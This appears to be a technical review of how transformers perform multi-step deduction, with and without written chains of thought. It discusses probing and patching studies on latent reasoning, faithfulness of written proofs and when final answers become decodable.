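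These positive results assume an idealised transformer. Each attention head spreads all its weight evenly over the tokens it selects, a token can attend only to earlier tokens, not itself, and a layer can normalise just part of a hidden state. Li and colleagues similarly proved that a constant-precision transformer can compute anything a circuit with *T* gates can, if it writes *T* steps and the length of its hidden states grows with log *n*.

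Informally, Horn clauses don't need an enormous number of steps because a model using forward chaining has to write each conclusion only once. Fiona's theory has four people and seven attributes, so it allows 28 statements of the form "Fiona is red". Fourteen of these are given as facts, which leaves at most 14 conclusions to write.

The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will produce them. Li and colleagues therefore also trained transformers on tasks such as evaluating a circuit, where each gate depends on earlier gates much as a conclusion depends on its conditions. A few layers were enough when the models wrote out their steps, but without written steps they needed a very large number of layers or failed.

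*The Kinetics of Reasoning* makes a similar comparison with 12-layer models. The training data contained all the individual facts about 1,000 invented entities, but two-hop questions about only 90% of them. On two-hop questions about the other entities, the model that answered directly scored 0%, while the one that wrote the intermediate entity first scored 100%. Writing out steps didn't help when the models had to find the one entity with two given attributes. The intermediate steps were correct 93% of the time, but the answer was correct only 1% of the time. The final step may have been too hard for the model to learn, even given the earlier steps.

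### A 12-step proof in three passes

Suppose a theory leads from a given fact through twelve conclusions, C1 to C12, each of which follows from the one before. A model that can complete four deductions per pass would reach only C4 if it had to answer directly, and would have to guess whether C12 is true. If it can write C4 down, C4 becomes a given fact and every later conclusion is four steps closer.

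| Pass | Depth of C12 at the start | Conclusions derived | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | C1 to C4 | C4 |
| 2 | 8 | C5 to C8 | C8 |
| 3 | 4 | C9 to C12 | "true" |

In practice the model would need more passes, because a sentence such as "Fiona is red" takes several tokens and each token takes one pass. A model that writes down every conclusion, as ProofWriter's iterative version does, has to make only one deduction at a time.

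Leaving conclusions out is riskier when rules have several conditions. Suppose C9 requires C7 as well as C8. The model derived C7 in the second pass but didn't write it down, so in the third pass C7 is three steps away again. C9 is then four steps away, and C12 is seven steps away, which is too far for one pass.

A later token can use what an earlier token worked out, but only in layers above the one where the result appeared, so the hidden states from the second pass don't solve the problem. If each deduction takes a quarter of the layers, C7 appeared three-quarters of the way up, and a later token that uses it has only enough layers left to derive C9. The model has to write a conclusion down as a token to make it available from the first layer.

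The depth of a conclusion therefore changes as the text grows. C12 has depth 12 at first but depth 4 once C8 is in the text. A researcher who kept the original labels would count twelve deductions in the third pass instead of four.

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, don't shorten the proof in this way. A dot is the same whatever the model has deduced, so it carries no conclusion back to the first layer, and C12 still has depth 12 after a hundred dots. But dots give the model extra positions where it can work in parallel, like the register tokens in Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-search model. A network that joins neighbouring links could cover twelve steps in four rounds if it had somewhere to store the joined stretches. Filler tokens might therefore increase the number of steps a model can complete in its layers. They can't remove the theoretical limit, because adding polynomially many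 dots only makes the prompt longer.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Some models take extra passes without writing any words, so a probe has no text to read. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied one such method, CODI. A CODI model produces six vectors in place of written tokens before it answers. It learns to do this by matching its hidden state just before the answer to the one it has after writing the steps out in full.

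Their main model has three layers. It starts with the first input, multiplies it by the next, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. It then repeats this with the result and each remaining input. If the inputs are 6, 9 and 4, the first step gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves a remainder of 5, and the second gives 5 × 4 + 1 = 21.

On two-hop problems like this one, the logit lens detected the intermediate result (here 5) in all six vectors, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. Linear probes found it with confidence close to 1. The last input (here 4) reached the answer position by a separate route. It could be decoded there, where the model combined it with the intermediate result, but not from the vectors.

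The researchers then changed the second input and patched in the original hidden state at one position at a time. Patching the marker just before the vectors could restore accuracy completely. Recovery was about 80% at the first vector and 70% at the second, but zero at the later ones, even though the intermediate result was still decodable there. However, when the answer position could attend to only one vector, any of the first four was enough to recover most of the accuracy, so some of the later vectors could still contribute to the answer.

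Both intermediate results were decodable on three-hop problems, but only the last one or two were decodable on problems with four to 31 hops, the longest tested. Liang and Pan varied the number of vectors from one to 20 and the number of layers from two to seven on 31-hop problems, and the pattern stayed the same, so giving the model more passes did not make it use them for more steps.

The arithmetic helps explain how the model could succeed without keeping track of every step. Multiplying by 10 and dividing by 50 leaves only five possible remainders, so most of the information about earlier steps no longer matters. Of the inputs from 1 to 49, 59% share a factor with 50 and erase some information. When the researchers replaced 50 with the prime number 41, no input from 1 to 40 erased anything. Accuracy fell sharply, and they could no longer decode even the last intermediate result from the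 vectors. They found the same contrast in a second task, where they could directly control how much information each step erased.

A correct answer to a 31-hop problem is therefore weak evidence that the model took 31 steps. Proofs can also let a model discard information. Once it has worked out that Fiona is green and red, it no longer needs the fact that she is young to conclude that she is nice. The model may have derived that fact earlier even if a probe can't find it at that point.

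### Changing a step in a written proof

When the steps are in words, researchers can change one and see whether the answer depends on it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. Starting from a correct written proof, they altered one step, such as changing "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", and deleted everything after it. They then measured

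loss = 100 × (*M*<sub>clean</sub> − *M*<sub>corrupted</sub>) / |*M*<sub>clean</sub>|

where *M* is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the best wrong one. If *M* falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%. A negative loss means that the model favoured the right answer more strongly after the change.

They also trained linear probes to recover the final truth value from hidden states at the ends of the steps. All figures except the step number are percentages:

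| Model | Accuracy | Average loss | Step with the largest loss (of 16) | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 20.6 | 16 | 91.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 100 | 84.3 | 16 | 91.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99 | −52.5 | 11 | 91.7 |

(The paper's text swaps the losses for Llama and DeepSeek. The figures here follow its tables.)

The probes did almost equally well on all three models, although changing the proof affected the models very differently. So a high probe score on a written proof doesn't show whether the answer depends on the proof.

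Ye and colleagues conclude that steps beyond the first 70–85% of a chain of thought have little effect or do harm. That doesn't fit their PrOntoQA results for Llama and DeepSeek, where changing the last step had the largest effect. Changing the last step would also have the largest effect on a model that just reads its answer from the last line.

They take Gemma's negative loss as a sign that it had already computed the answer and that the written proof interfered. But the experiment changes one step and removes all the later ones, so it can't separate the two effects. They acknowledge that a small loss could also mean that the earlier steps already determined the answer.

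### When the final answer becomes decodable

A probe that can decode the answer before the model has written the steps leading to it can't simply be reading those steps. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 12 sets of questions in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*. They trained a small non-linear probe for each layer to predict the final answer from one hidden state at a time. Their models were Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they trained further on the tasks.

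One task was parity, where the model has to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. It goes through the list in writing. The table gives the readout's probability for the right answer, where guessing would give 0.5:

| Point in the written count | Qwen2.5 7B, with further training | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Three digits before the last | 0.49 | – |
| Two digits before the last | 0.51 | 0.52 |
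| One digit before the last | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| After the last digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Highest value after the count | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The whole list is in the prompt, so the models could have computed ahead of the text, but the readout showed no sign that they were even one digit ahead. By the time the answer became decodable, the written count was complete, so the jump to 0.97 may only show that the readout can distinguish an odd count from an even one.

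Without written steps, the models' accuracy on parity was close to chance. Xu and colleagues link this to the theoretical limits of transformers, but those limits are at most part of the explanation, because Li and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer can learn parity without written steps.

Similarly, in a task about whether two points lie on the same loop, the answer became decodable only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

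On questions that mainly require knowledge, such as those in CommonsenseQA and the general-knowledge test MMLU, the answer was partly decodable within the first few tokens. These early readouts were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning, so they look more like a first guess than the result of a completed hidden proof. They can still help identify questions that don't need reasoning. When the researchers let Qwen3-32B answer directly whenever the early readout was confident, it skipped the reasoning on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions and none of the parity questions, and average accuracy across all tasks barely changed.

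Xu and colleagues also tested whether early hidden states predict how long the reasoning will be. They did for parity, but the length in that task depends on the number of digits in the prompt. Predictions were poor on the loop task, where the length depends on the path between the two points. A probe for proof depth could similarly appear to work by detecting theory size instead.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared easy and hard questions in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They tried to predict each model's final answer at many points in its chain of thought, in three ways. They applied a probe to the hidden states up to that point, used a prompt to force the model to answer immediately, and had a second language model judge whether the text so far indicated an answer.

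On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, well before the text indicated an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved more gradually. The researchers measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and the text reader changed over the chain of thought, with 0 meaning that they improved at the same rate:

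| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

One study calls the reasoning on many MMLU questions "performative", because the model keeps writing after its answer is decodable. The contrast with harder questions is clear for DeepSeek-R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS. On MMLU, the answer was decodable earlier in the full DeepSeek-R1 than in its smaller versions. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the reasoning.

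These results give little evidence of how many deductions a model completes before it writes. MMLU questions mostly test recall, so a model may have the answer early without taking any intermediate steps, as on the factual chains that Liu and colleagues studied. Neither set of questions comes with labelled proof steps.

The choice of probe also matters. Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes on single tokens scored near chance, so they used a probe that learns which earlier tokens to draw on. This probe is better at finding the answer, but it can also use candidate answers that appear anywhere in the text so far.

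### Telling deduction from reading

Suppose a model has written "Fiona is smart" and a probe then decodes "smart" from later hidden states. The probe could be detecting the written word, in which case counting it as a new deduction would credit the current pass with work from an earlier one. Counting only unwritten conclusions avoids this, but it doesn't show whether the model derived them from the original facts or from the sentence it had just written.

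Researchers could separate these possibilities by changing the theory and the written text independently. Suppose the prompt contains Fiona's theory and the query "Fiona is nice", followed by the written steps "Fiona is green. Fiona is young. Fiona is smart." A probe for provability then reads two statements. "Fiona is smart" is already in the text, while "Fiona is nice" is two steps further on. The table shows which of them the probe should read as provable:

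| Change | If the probe only reads the text | If the model deduces from the theory alone | If the model continues from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | smart | smart and nice | smart and nice |
| In the theory, replace "Fiona is cold" with "Fiona is round" | smart | neither | smart and nice |
| Replace the written steps with filler tokens | neither | smart and nice | neither |

The column for a model that deduces from the theory alone assumes that the model can complete all five steps in one pass. A real model might also combine the theory and the text, for example by using the text only when the theory doesn't contradict it.

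Every sentence in an ordinary written proof is true, so a probe trained on such proofs could learn to classify a statement as provable whenever it appears in the text. Training the probe on prompts without written steps would reduce this risk. Breaking the rule that smart people are red, as in the earlier patching example, would also test the probe. If it still classifies "nice" as provable afterwards, it may be relying on a pattern in how such proofs usually end.

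The experiment would also need controls for position, like those Mehrafarin and Konstas used. It would be better to keep the text the same length than to delete everything after the changed step, as Ye and colleagues did.

If the model passes these tests, researchers can look for the layers where "red" and then "nice" become decodable after the written word "smart". Finding these layers would be evidence of two deductions in the current pass, although the whole proof has five. Repeating the measurement after each written conclusion would give a separate count for each pass. For the model with the 12-step proof, the count should be four each time, even though the last pass ends at C12.
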